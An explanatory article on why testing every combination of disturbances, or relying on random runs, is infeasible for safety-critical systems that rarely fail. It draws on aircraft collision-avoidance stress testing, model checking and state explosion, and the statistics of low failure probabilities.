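# Why testing every combination of disturbances is infeasible for safety-critical systems that rarely fail

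## What it means to test every combination of disturbances

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or destroy property, such as the software that keeps aircraft from colliding or the controller of an automated car. Developers have to show how such a system behaves under conditions it does not control, such as gusts, sensor faults or another driver swerving. They do much of this work through stress testing, in which they connect the system to a simulated world, vary the conditions and look for accidents. The most thorough stress test would try every combination of conditions that could arise. Researchers commonly hold that this is infeasible, and that picking conditions at random does little better once a system is mature enough that it almost never fails.

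Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations can explore conditions that would be difficult, expensive or unsafe to reproduce with real aircraft, but that they may miss some of the complexity of real operations. Developers therefore also run flight tests.

### One simulated run

The system under test is the controller, software or vehicle being tested for safety. The environment is everything in the simulation that the system interacts with but does not control. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give a small example in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, in which a car with imperfect sensors approaches a crosswalk from 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian sets out to cross. The car's driving software is the system under test. The pedestrian's movements and the errors in the sensor readings are disturbances,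 meaning inputs from the environment that the software cannot control. The values of all the disturbances at one time step make up a disturbance combination.

A run is one simulation from start to finish. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian in their starting positions. At each time step, it applies one disturbance combination, which moves the pedestrian and shifts the sensor reading. The software uses the reading to decide whether to brake, and the simulator computes the new positions. If the new state is one the testers have declared unacceptable, here a collision, the run ends as a failure. Otherwise, the next step begins, up to the run's horizon, a fixed maximum number of steps.

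A scenario is a starting state together with the full sequence of disturbance combinations. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats the system and the environment as fixed, so the simulation becomes a function f that maps a sequence of disturbances x to a sequence of states f(x). Under this treatment the scenario determines the outcome, so each one needs to be run only once, and it makes sense to speak of having run them all. The preprint of the same survey, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), also allows x to represent conditions that do not change during a run, such as a constant wind.

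Testers also need a disturbance model, which specifies which disturbances can occur and, where possible, how probable each one is. Experts can write one from experience, or statisticians can fit one to data. For aircraft, the data come from raw radar tracks. Katz and colleagues describe finding the occasions when two aircraft came near each other, extracting the relevant variables, and fitting a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables depend on one another. For instance, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce encounters that hardly ever happen.

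### Two aircraft and a prototype of ACAS X

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this kind of test to the collision avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. This equipment tracks nearby traffic and, when a collision looks imminent, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. Regulators currently require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works from hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), picks the manoeuvre with the best score in a numerical table, which its designers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes before then, while the US Federal Aviation Administration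 (FAA) was still developing the system.

In Lee and colleagues' basic test, two aircraft each carry the same prototype, and a run lasts at most 50 steps of one second each. The starting positions, speeds and headings come from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM). According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), encounters drawn from this model are based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, and they reflect how air traffic control makes the paths of two aircraft depend on each other. Lee and colleagues drew a starting state once and kept it fixed while they searched for a failure.

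The disturbances are the two pilots' commands. Every second, each pilot commands an airspeed acceleration, a vertical rate and a turn rate. A disturbance combination therefore consists of six numbers per step, or up to 300 over a full run of 50 steps. LLCEM supplies the probabilities of these commands. After the first advisory, the pilot keeps flying as intended for five seconds and then complies perfectly. From that point, the vertical command follows the advisory, while the other two commands continue to vary. Pilots respond to later advisories in the same encounter after three seconds. The simulated sensors have no noise, and the aircraft respond to commands deterministically.

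A run counts as a failure when the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which aviation specialists call a near mid-air collision. The definition is deliberately wide, since most aircraft that pass this close would still miss each other.

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program. Lee and colleagues could feed it inputs and read its advisories, but they could not see its code or the internal state it kept from one second to the next. Such a system is called a black box. Corso and colleagues extend the term to systems too complex to reason about explicitly, such as very large neural networks, even when an engineer could in principle read every number inside them. Lee and colleagues controlled the simulation without access to its state by setting the seed of its random number generator at each step. A seed is a number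 that determines what the generator draws, so a list of seeds identifies a scenario, and replaying the list reproduces the encounter exactly.

### Three questions a test campaign may ask

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often treat as one when they ask whether a system is "safe". All three start from a safety property, written ψ, which is a statement that some bad event never happens. For the two aircraft, ψ is the statement that they are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

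Falsification tests whether a system can fail by searching for a disturbance sequence x for which f(x) violates ψ. The disturbance model can be simple, since it only has to specify which disturbances are possible. One failing scenario proves that a failure exists, and anyone can replay it to check. Showing that no failure exists is much harder. A tester who relies only on runs has to cover every scenario, and even a billion safe runs are not enough if any scenario remains untested.

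For many systems, we also learn very little about the software by finding through falsification that a failure exists. Lee and colleagues observe that failures can almost always occur if the environment behaves badly enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash.

Most-likely failure analysis looks for the disturbance sequence x that violates ψ and has the highest p(x), the probability assigned by the disturbance model. (When disturbances vary continuously, as the pilots' commands do, p(x) is a probability density, which can rank two scenarios but does not give the chance of either.) Being certain that no likelier failure exists again requires testing every scenario, or an argument that makes this unnecessary. If the search stops early, the true most likely failure is at least as likely as the best one found.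 Koren and colleagues stress the value of the exact answer, because every other failure is then at most as likely. This limits the probability of each failure but not their total, since a million different failing scenarios with a probability of one in a billion each add up to one chance in a thousand.

The goal of failure probability estimation is to find the total probability of the disturbances that lead to failure. Corso and colleagues define this probability as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when f(x) violates ψ and 0 otherwise, with x drawn from the disturbance model. This is the share of runs that would end in failure if scenarios were drawn from the model indefinitely. A regulator needs this number to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and a collection of striking failures cannot replace it. Estimating it does not require testing every scenario, but it does require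 a disturbance model with accurate probabilities, whereas falsification needs only a list of possible disturbances.

Any failure probability computed from the aircraft simulations depends on the pilot model and the starting states. ACAS X gives pilots an early traffic alert before it gives any instruction, and a pilot who has just heard one is less likely to make a sudden manoeuvre toward the other aircraft. The simulator leaves out this effect, so Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such manoeuvres are rarer in reality than in the model. They also drew the starting states from encounters likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, so the simulations can only give a failure probability per dangerous encounter, which is far higher than the probability per flight.

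### Complete relative to what?

Exhaustive testing means running every scenario that the disturbance model allows. A tester who could do this would find every failure. If the model also gave each scenario a probability, the tester could identify the most likely failure and add up the probabilities of all the failures to get the failure probability.

Testing every combination of disturbances means testing every sequence of them over a whole scenario, not just every combination possible in a single second. A list of single-second combinations would be far shorter, but it would leave out the effects of earlier events. Whether a steep descent is harmless depends on where the other aircraft is, which depends on what both pilots did in the preceding seconds. The advisory that the pilot hears also depends on what the prototype has stored from those seconds. Lee and colleagues describe failures as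 arising from this sequential interaction between system and environment.

Even a complete list of sequences is complete only within limits that the testers set. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which tests collision avoidance software for ships, defines testing as evaluating a system on chosen subsets of its parameters and inputs, and verification as proving that the system behaves correctly for all parameters and inputs in a specified space. Somebody has to specify that space, and the proof does not cover anything outside it.

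The disturbance model sets the first of these limits. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. The pilots in Lee and colleagues' simulation always comply with an advisory once the delay is over. A tester could run every scenario in that simulation, and truthfully call the test exhaustive, without checking anything like the Überlingen collision. The simulation also omits sensor noise.

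The horizon and the time step also limit the list. With 50 steps of one second, the list leaves out any conflict that develops in the second minute and any manoeuvre that starts and stops between two steps. A vertical rate can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible scenarios. To get a finite list, testers must restrict each disturbance to a few values, and they need a separate reason to think that nothing happens at the untested values in between.

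One could make the list manageable by using fewer actors, fewer values and a shorter horizon. Koren and colleagues object that this may remove the complexity that produces rare but important failures. Their objection is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the system. If a proof shows that the simplified version behaves at least as badly as the full one, the simplification won't hide failures. Without such a proof, the results of an exhaustive test are certain only for the simplified version.

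Corso and colleagues accept that the number of possible tests is infinite and discuss weaker standards for deciding when to stop. A tester can stop when the estimated failure probability is below a threshold with high confidence. A tester can also measure how evenly the tested sequences fill the space of possible sequences, for example by the size of the largest region that contains no tested point. A third standard measures how evenly the states visited in simulation fill the state space, but some states are unreachable under any disturbances, so full coverage may be impossible. None of these standards is exhaustive in the sense above, because a failure can lie in an untested gap.

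### The two claims

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for seeking an alternative to exhaustive or random testing. First, the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so testing all of them is "generally intractable". Second, failures in mature safety-critical systems can be extremely rare and difficult to reach, so random testing (running scenarios drawn from the disturbance model, also known as direct Monte Carlo) may take a very large number of runs to find one. Corso and colleagues give the same two reasons, and Sitorus and colleagues give the first for ships.

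This agreement is only limited evidence for the claims. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford co-authored the papers by Lee, Corso, Koren and Katz, and Sitorus and colleagues take their framework from Corso's survey. These papers also state the claims mostly in their introductions, to motivate a method.

Having too many scenarios to test and rarely failing are independent properties of a system. If a system has a short list of scenarios, exhaustive testing will find a failure even if it occurs in only one of them. If a system has an astronomical number of scenarios but fails in a tenth of them, random testing will find a failure in about ten runs on average. Both methods are impractical only when the same system has both properties under the same disturbance model. Researchers developed guided search for this situation. It uses the results of earlier runs, such as how close the two aircraft came,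 to choose the next scenario.

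## How fast the number of scenarios grows

The number of scenarios grows exponentially with time. If n disturbances each take one of k values at every time step, a single step allows kⁿ combinations. All of these combinations are possible again at the next step, whatever happened before, so each further step multiplies the number of scenarios by kⁿ. From one starting state, T steps therefore allow (kⁿ)ᵀ = kⁿᵀ scenarios.

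In Lee and colleagues' test, the two pilots' commands consist of up to 300 numbers per scenario. If each could take only two values, such as a left turn and a right turn at a fixed rate, there would be 2³⁰⁰ scenarios, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer completing a million runs a second would need about 6 × 10⁷⁶ years to test them all.

Advisories fix some of the vertical commands, which lowers the number of scenarios, but far too many remain to test. Even if advisories fixed both vertical commands for the entire run, four numbers per second would still be free to vary, which gives 2²⁰⁰ scenarios, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

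Faster computers don't help much either. With two values for each of the six commands, there are 64 possible combinations every second. At a million runs a second, a tester can cover every seven-second scenario in 51 days, every eight-second scenario in nine years and every nine-second scenario in about 570 years. A machine a thousand times faster could cover scenarios less than two seconds longer in the same time.

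### How often the disturbances may change

The exponent is the number of disturbances times the number of steps, so a tester can reduce the number of scenarios by letting the disturbances change less often. If both pilots hold their commands constant for the whole run, a scenario contains only six numbers. Ten values for each give one million scenarios, which take one second to compute at the speed above. Lee and colleagues mention similar earlier work, in which testers sweep across a model with a few parameters.

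| How often pilots may change their commands | Numbers in a scenario | Scenarios with two values each | Scenarios with ten values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 64 | 10⁶ |
| Every ten seconds | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| Every second | 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |
| Every half second | 600 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁶⁰⁰ |

Halving the time step doubles T, which squares the number of scenarios from kⁿᵀ to (kⁿᵀ)². Most of the added scenarios have nearly the same effect as existing ones, because an airliner cannot follow a command that reverses every half second. The count therefore overstates the variety in what the aircraft do.

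However, holding the pilots' commands constant during a run excludes near mid-air collisions that depend on a manoeuvre starting at a particular second. Lee and colleagues found several that resulted from well-timed vertical manoeuvres. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilot had responded to it. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb, and a later advisory to reverse came too late.

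Adding actors also increases the exponent. A third aircraft adds three commands per second, which raises the total to 450 numbers and gives about 3 × 10¹³⁵ scenarios if each number can take two values. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses six numbers per pedestrian per step, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. Going from one pedestrian to two therefore squares the number of scenarios.

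All of these counts assume that any disturbance combination can follow any other, which is false in many systems. *Simulator Semantics for System Level Formal Verification* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2015) requires a system to withstand only "admissible" sequences of disturbances. There may be limits on how many faults occur in a given period, how close together they come and how long each one lasts. In one example, an engine's fuel controller relies on four sensors, of which two can fail. At least a second passes between faults, and each ends within a second.

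Such limits can greatly reduce the number of scenarios. Suppose that in each of 50 seconds either nothing fails, or the first of those two sensors fails, or the second does. That gives 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, scenarios. If the disturbance model allows at most three faults in the 50 seconds, only 161,801 remain, and the count grows roughly as the cube of the number of seconds instead of exponentially. The tests would not include a run with four faults, so their value depends on whether three is the right limit. Mancini and colleagues also warn that a finite list of admissible sequences can still take months to simulate.

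### Dijkstra's multiplier

Around 1970, Edsger Dijkstra used the same kind of count to argue against relying on tests. His example was the circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in his university's computer. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, the same as the number of nine-second scenarios in the aircraft example with two values per command. His manuscript *On the reliability of programs* puts the circuit's speed at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second, so trying every pair once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he gave a figure of more than 10,000 years for the same circuit and called exhaustive testing "entirely out of the question".

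In the half century since that estimate, hardware has become fast enough to test all 2⁵⁴ pairs. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second would take about 208 days, and a thousand such cores would take five hours. However, current machines multiply 64-bit numbers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and the same thousand cores would need about 10¹⁹ years to test those. The aircraft example is larger still, with an exponent of 300.

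The multiplier is also easier to test than collision avoidance software because it has no memory. Its answer for one pair of numbers does not depend on earlier pairs, so testing every pair once is enough.

Dijkstra's reasoning holds no matter how fast the machine is. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can only test a sample of cases, and that sample may omit whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra argued for studying the internal structure until one can show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. The methods below are meant to show this, either from how smoothly the outcome changes or from the fact that different scenarios lead to the same situation.

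### Values between the grid points

When disturbances vary continuously, testers usually choose a grid of evenly spaced values for each one. Suppose one aircraft flies level and the other climbs or descends at a constant rate of up to 1,500 feet per minute. A grid with a spacing of 500 feet per minute has seven points. If the aircraft come too close only at climb rates between 610 and 690 feet per minute, the grid will miss every failure because it tests no rate between 500 and 1,000.

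A bound on how fast the outcome changes would close this gap. If the aircraft pass each other after 30 seconds, raising the vertical rate by one foot per minute changes their vertical separation at that moment by half a foot. Every rate in the range is within 250 feet per minute of a tested one, so the separation in an untested run differs from that in the nearest tested run by at most 125 feet. If every tested run ends with at least 300 feet of vertical separation, every untested run has at least 175, which is more than the 100 feet that define a near mid-air collision. Seven runs are then enough to prove that infinitely many scenarios are safe. If one tested run ends with only 200 feet, the proof fails, because an untested run near it could end with 75.

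Mathematicians call the half foot in this example a Lipschitz constant. In general, let m(x) be the margin by which scenario x avoids failure, so that a run fails when m(x) is zero or less. The constant L satisfies

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

for every pair of scenarios x and y. A safe run with margin m(x) then rules out failure at every scenario closer than m(x)/L.

Collision avoidance software tends to break this condition. A tiny change in the other aircraft's path can switch an advisory from "climb" to "descend". If the pilot complies at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft's altitude after 20 seconds differs by about 1,000 feet between the two cases. Where the outcome jumps like this, no finite L exists. A tester could handle each side of a jump separately, but would first have to find the jumps, which is difficult in a black-box system. The tester could also estimate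 L from the steepest change seen between runs, but untested scenarios may contain a steeper one.

Any such bound also needs a measure of distance between scenarios, and the choice is not obvious when one disturbance is a turn rate and another is an acceleration. Lee and colleagues discuss search methods that look for the simulated state closest to a target, and they also consider it unclear how to measure distance when a state has many variables of different types and scales.

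Even with a good bound, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of disturbance values in a scenario. If each value is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two scenarios is the largest difference in any one value, a grid needs ten points along each dimension to put every scenario within 0.05 of a tested one. For scenarios with d values, the grid has 10ᵈ points, which is ten for one value, a million for six and 10³⁰⁰ for the full aircraft example. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

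If the tester knows only L, no arrangement of the test points avoids this exponential growth. Suppose every run so far has ended with the same margin c. Each run rules out failures only within a distance of c/L, so it clears a cube with sides of 2c/L. At any scenario outside these cubes, the margin could still fall to zero without exceeding the rate L or changing any test result. The tester therefore has to cover the whole space with cubes, which takes at least (L/2c)ᵈ runs. When L is twenty times c, that is again 10ᵈ.

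The argument assumes that all 300 numbers could matter. A failure that occurs only when all of them lie in the upper halves of their ranges occupies one part in 2³⁰⁰ of the space, and no feasible grid or random sample would find it. If a failure needs only two of the numbers to be in their upper halves, it occupies a quarter of the space, and a handful of runs would reveal it. Records of past software faults suggest that few factors usually interact, which makes real systems easier to test than the worst case. Adding dimensions makes the space harder to cover, but it does not reduce the precision with which a random sample estimates a failure probability.

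### Scenarios that lead to the same state

The main objection to the count kⁿᵀ is that it counts sequences, whereas a system's future depends only on its present state. If two scenarios bring the aircraft and the software into exactly the same state at second 20, the same things can happen after both, so the tester needs to explore what follows only once.

If the pilot in the grid example chooses one of the seven vertical rates every second for 30 seconds, there are 7³⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁵, possible sequences. But if the aircraft takes up each new rate at once, its final altitude depends only on the sum of the 30 rates. Each rate is a whole multiple of 500 feet per minute, from −3 to +3, so the multiples add up to a whole number from −90 to +90, which gives only 181 possible final altitudes.

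A tester can exploit this by working forward one second at a time. The seven rates lead to seven altitudes after one second and to 13 after two, instead of 49, because climbing and then levelling off ends at the same height as levelling off and then climbing. After t seconds there are 6t + 1 altitudes. Simulating one second from each altitude at each rate takes 18,480 one-second simulations for the whole half minute and covers all 7³⁰ sequences.

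The sequences form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Merging equal states turns the tree into a graph in which several paths can lead to the same node. Saving the simulator's state helps less. Mancini and colleagues describe simulators that can store a state and return to it, so that a beginning shared by several scenarios is simulated only once. In a tree with 64 branches at every step and 50 steps, this reduces the number of simulated steps by a factor of about 49, but the number of endings stays at 64⁵⁰. According to Mancini and colleagues, developers of these shortcuts had relied on an intuitive idea of how simulators behave, which made it hard to check whether a shortcut skipped relevant behaviour, so they formally defined what a simulator does.

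Merging scenarios that reach the same state also works for all three testing tasks. To learn whether any failure exists, a tester only has to record which states are reachable. To find the most likely failure, the tester stores the probability of the most likely path to each state. To compute the failure probability, the tester stores the total probability of all paths to each state. The last two tasks need a disturbance model in which the probabilities at each step depend only on the current state.

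Model checking is the established method for exploring such graphs. *Model Checking*, the 2009 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, describes it as an automatic search of a system's finite state graph for violations of a stated property. For one widely used class of properties, the search time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, not exponentially with the length of the horizon.

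The graph can be enormous, however, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Emerson and colleagues call this state explosion. If n components run side by side and each has m states, the whole system may have mⁿ states. Tripakis (2019) gives examples in the *Formal System Modeling* lecture slides. Ten processes with ten states each can form ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations. Doubling the number of states per process gives about 10¹³, while doubling the number of processes gives 10²⁰. A program with only three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ possible states, more than 10²⁸.

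In the altitude example too, adding a second independent quantity, moved by its own command, raises the number of one-second simulations from 18,480 to about 15 million. With six quantities, the number reaches about 1.6 × 10¹⁹, which would take half a million years on a computer that performs a million a second. The original list for six quantities has about 10¹⁵² sequences, so merging still reduces the count by more than 130 orders of magnitude. In this simple system, the number of simulations grows as a power of the horizon but exponentially with the number of quantities.

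Emerson and colleagues estimated that a tool that stores every state separately may be adequate for systems of about a million states. Checking larger systems requires some regularity the tool can exploit, such as symmetry. If ten identical cars each have ten states and it does not matter which car is in which state, the 10¹⁰ combinations reduce to 92,378. Engineers can also leave out detail that is irrelevant to the property being checked, or store large sets of states in a compact form without listing each one. They have used these techniques to check some systems with far too many states to list.

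### Hidden memory in a black box

To merge two scenarios, a tester has to know that they have reached the same state, including the contents of the software's memory. ACAS X estimates the other aircraft's motion by tracking its distance, bearing and altitude over time. Two encounters can have the aircraft in identical positions at identical speeds but different estimates in the software, which may lead to different advisories. A tester who merged them based only on position and speed could discard the one that ends in a collision.

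Lee and colleagues could not inspect this memory, so they identified each state by the list of random seeds that had led to it. Two different lists count as different states even when the software and the aircraft are in the same condition, so the search works on the full tree. Koren and colleagues did the same for one of their two search methods and gave the other the positions and velocities of the pedestrians relative to the car.

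Continuous disturbances create a separate obstacle because, as Lee and colleagues point out, every sample from a continuous distribution is unique. Two runs therefore almost never reach exactly the same state, even in a fully transparent simulator. A tester can round the states until some coincide, but must then show that rounding cannot hide a failure, for instance with a bound like the one in the grid example.

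Corso and colleagues note that model checking extends to some black boxes, but that complete coverage may need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. For example, controller software might count its time steps and give a wrong command once the count reaches some number N. No test shorter than N steps will reveal the fault. If the tester knows the maximum number of states the software's memory can have, they can work out how long such a count can run. Without that knowledge, no test length is enough to rule out the fault.

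### Worst-case theorems

Theorists have also studied how hard it is to decide whether a system can reach a failure, given a full description of it. They often model machines that combine software with physical motion as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "no advisory" and "climb", and rules for how continuous quantities like altitude change in each mode and when the mode switches.

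In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) identified a boundary between the hybrid automata for which an algorithm can settle this question and those for which none can. An algorithm exists for initialized rectangular automata, in which each continuous quantity evolves independently, at a rate within fixed limits, and restarts from a new value whenever those limits change. If the quantities may keep their old values when the limits change, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every automaton of that kind. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) regard this as the result that best shows the essential limits of the field.

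Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis* that the proof is a reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines, which are simple programs that can raise, lower and test two counters. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops. A hybrid automaton can imitate the machine by storing each counter in a continuous quantity, for example by halving the quantity each time the counter goes up. If the automaton reaches a designated mode exactly when the program stops, an algorithm that could always predict whether it reaches that mode would also solve the halting problem.

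This imitation needs unlimited running time and unlimited precision, because the stored quantity must be able to halve any number of times. A fixed horizon and a finite list of values rule out both. In the aircraft example, all 2³⁰⁰ scenarios could in principle be checked by running each one. The test is therefore infeasible because there are too many scenarios, not because the problem is undecidable.

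For finite systems, the relevant theorems concern computation time. Emerson and colleagues write that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case if P differs from PSPACE, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class it can solve with memory bounded in the same way, however long it takes. The input here is the description of the system, and a few lines of code can describe a counter with 2⁶⁴ states.

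A similar result applies to neural networks, which are increasingly part of the system under test. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes such a network violate a given property. A computer can check a proposed violation quickly, but a fast method that always finds one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem is hard because N units have up to 2ᴺ patterns of on and off, although the network is a linear function and easy to analyse once a tester fixes the pattern. A network with 300 units can have as many patterns as the aircraft example has scenarios. The theorem also covers only a single pass through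 the network, and a 50-second run contains 50 or more passes.

These theorems are worst-case results. They show that any method will be slow, or will fail, on some systems in a class, but a given aircraft or network may not be one of them. In a real network, many units stay on or stay off throughout the region of interest, so the tester can ignore their other setting. Corso and colleagues note that researchers have verified properties of small networks, though networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. Emerson and colleagues report steady progress over 28 years on special types of system that occur often in practice. Clarke writes in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case, but that engineers can now verify systems with astronomical numbers of states.

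Designers can also make a system easier to check. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only programs whose structure keeps the necessary reasoning short, instead of looking for ways to verify arbitrary programs. His proposal and the successes of model checking both depend on access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had no such access, so they could not use the system's structure to shorten the list of scenarios.

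## How many random runs a low failure rate requires

Random testing avoids the enormous counts above because the tester doesn't try to cover every scenario. The share of random runs that fail is an estimate of the failure probability, p, and the accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of runs and on p.

### Why the number of disturbances drops out

Suppose each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. A scenario made up of six numbers produces one score, and so does a scenario made up of 300. If the tester draws the scenarios independently, the scores behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n tosses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

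standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 1% of encounters between two aircraft end in failure, a tester who runs 10,000 random encounters will see about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. This holds whether the pilots change their commands every second or never. Extra disturbances make random testing take longer only if they slow down each run.

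However, a random sample estimates the total probability of failure, and it can easily miss a particular failure that occurs only once in 10¹² encounters.

Rarity matters because testers have to judge the error against p. An error of 0.1 percentage points is acceptable when p is 1% and useless when p is one in a million. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

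The tester expects to see np failures. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether the tester needed ten thousand runs or ten billion to collect them.

### Two sample sizes

Testers of a mature system often see no failures at all and want to know what that proves. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a confidence level C, such as 95%, and asks for enough runs that a system with failure probability p would get through all of them with a chance of only 1 − C. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

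n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

For a small failure probability p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p failure-free runs for 95% confidence and about 4.6/p for 99%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for industrial safety software. In its table, 30,000 failure-free demands support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, and 46,000 support it at 99%.

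A system must fail much less often than its target rate, p, to pass such a test reliably. A system that fails at exactly the target rate will complete 3/p runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that fails a tenth as often will do so about 74% of the time. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/p runs in total to support the same claim.

A tester who wants to measure p, instead of showing that it lies below a limit, can set the relative error to a chosen value d and solve for n:

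n ≈ 1/(p d²)

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative standard error of d = 10% takes about 100/p random runs. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the equivalent rule that when p is about 10⁻ʳ, a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. Getting within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence takes almost four times as many runs.

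| Failure probability per run | Average number of runs until the first failure | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The number of runs required grows in proportion to 1/p, far more slowly than the number of scenarios, which grows exponentially. At a million runs a second, a tester would collect 100 billion runs in 28 hours but could not finish the list of ten-second scenarios in 30,000 years. Whether random testing is feasible therefore depends heavily on how long one run takes. Monteiro and colleagues note that some engineering simulations need up to several days of processor time per evaluation. At one day each, even the million runs for p = 10⁻⁴ would take 2,700 years.

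### A one-in-a-billion target

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the best-known case against measuring very low failure rates in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software for which regulators accept a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a flight of one to ten hours. They treated it as a black box and counted any wrong output as a failure.

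Butler and Finelli's main example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time between them is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one unit until it fails would therefore take 1.14 million years on average. Ten units would take 114,000 years, 100 units 11,400 years and 10,000 units 114 years. They note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. They also point out that a test ending at the first failure is the shortest possible one and has a high risk of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one.

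They also converted the target into a failure probability per input. A flight control program typically runs ten times a second, so it handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To meet the target, its probability of failing on each input must be no more than about 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

These figures assume that the chance of failure per input stays constant throughout the mission. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes with time would require even more testing, because the tester would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. Each estimate would require putting the system into a random state suited to that moment and then feeding it random inputs.

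Developers normally test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test it again. Reliability growth models use the trend in these results to predict the failure rate of the final version, which could in principle save most of the testing. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the target. According to this line, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would cause a failure once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, that bug would take 340,000 years on average to appear. For the other five programs, the waiting time for the last bug ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

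These waiting times assume that the straight line continues across eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives reasons to doubt such trends. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of use. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the program's earlier history gives no information about how bad that fault is. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

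**Testing faster than real time.** If a system handles K inputs per hour over a t-hour mission with an allowed failure probability of P, and testing one input takes R hours, the expected testing time until the first failure is about RKt/P. Butler and Finelli calculated this time for a ten-hour mission with P = 10⁻⁹, assuming each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

| Inputs the system handles in operation | Expected test time |
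|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

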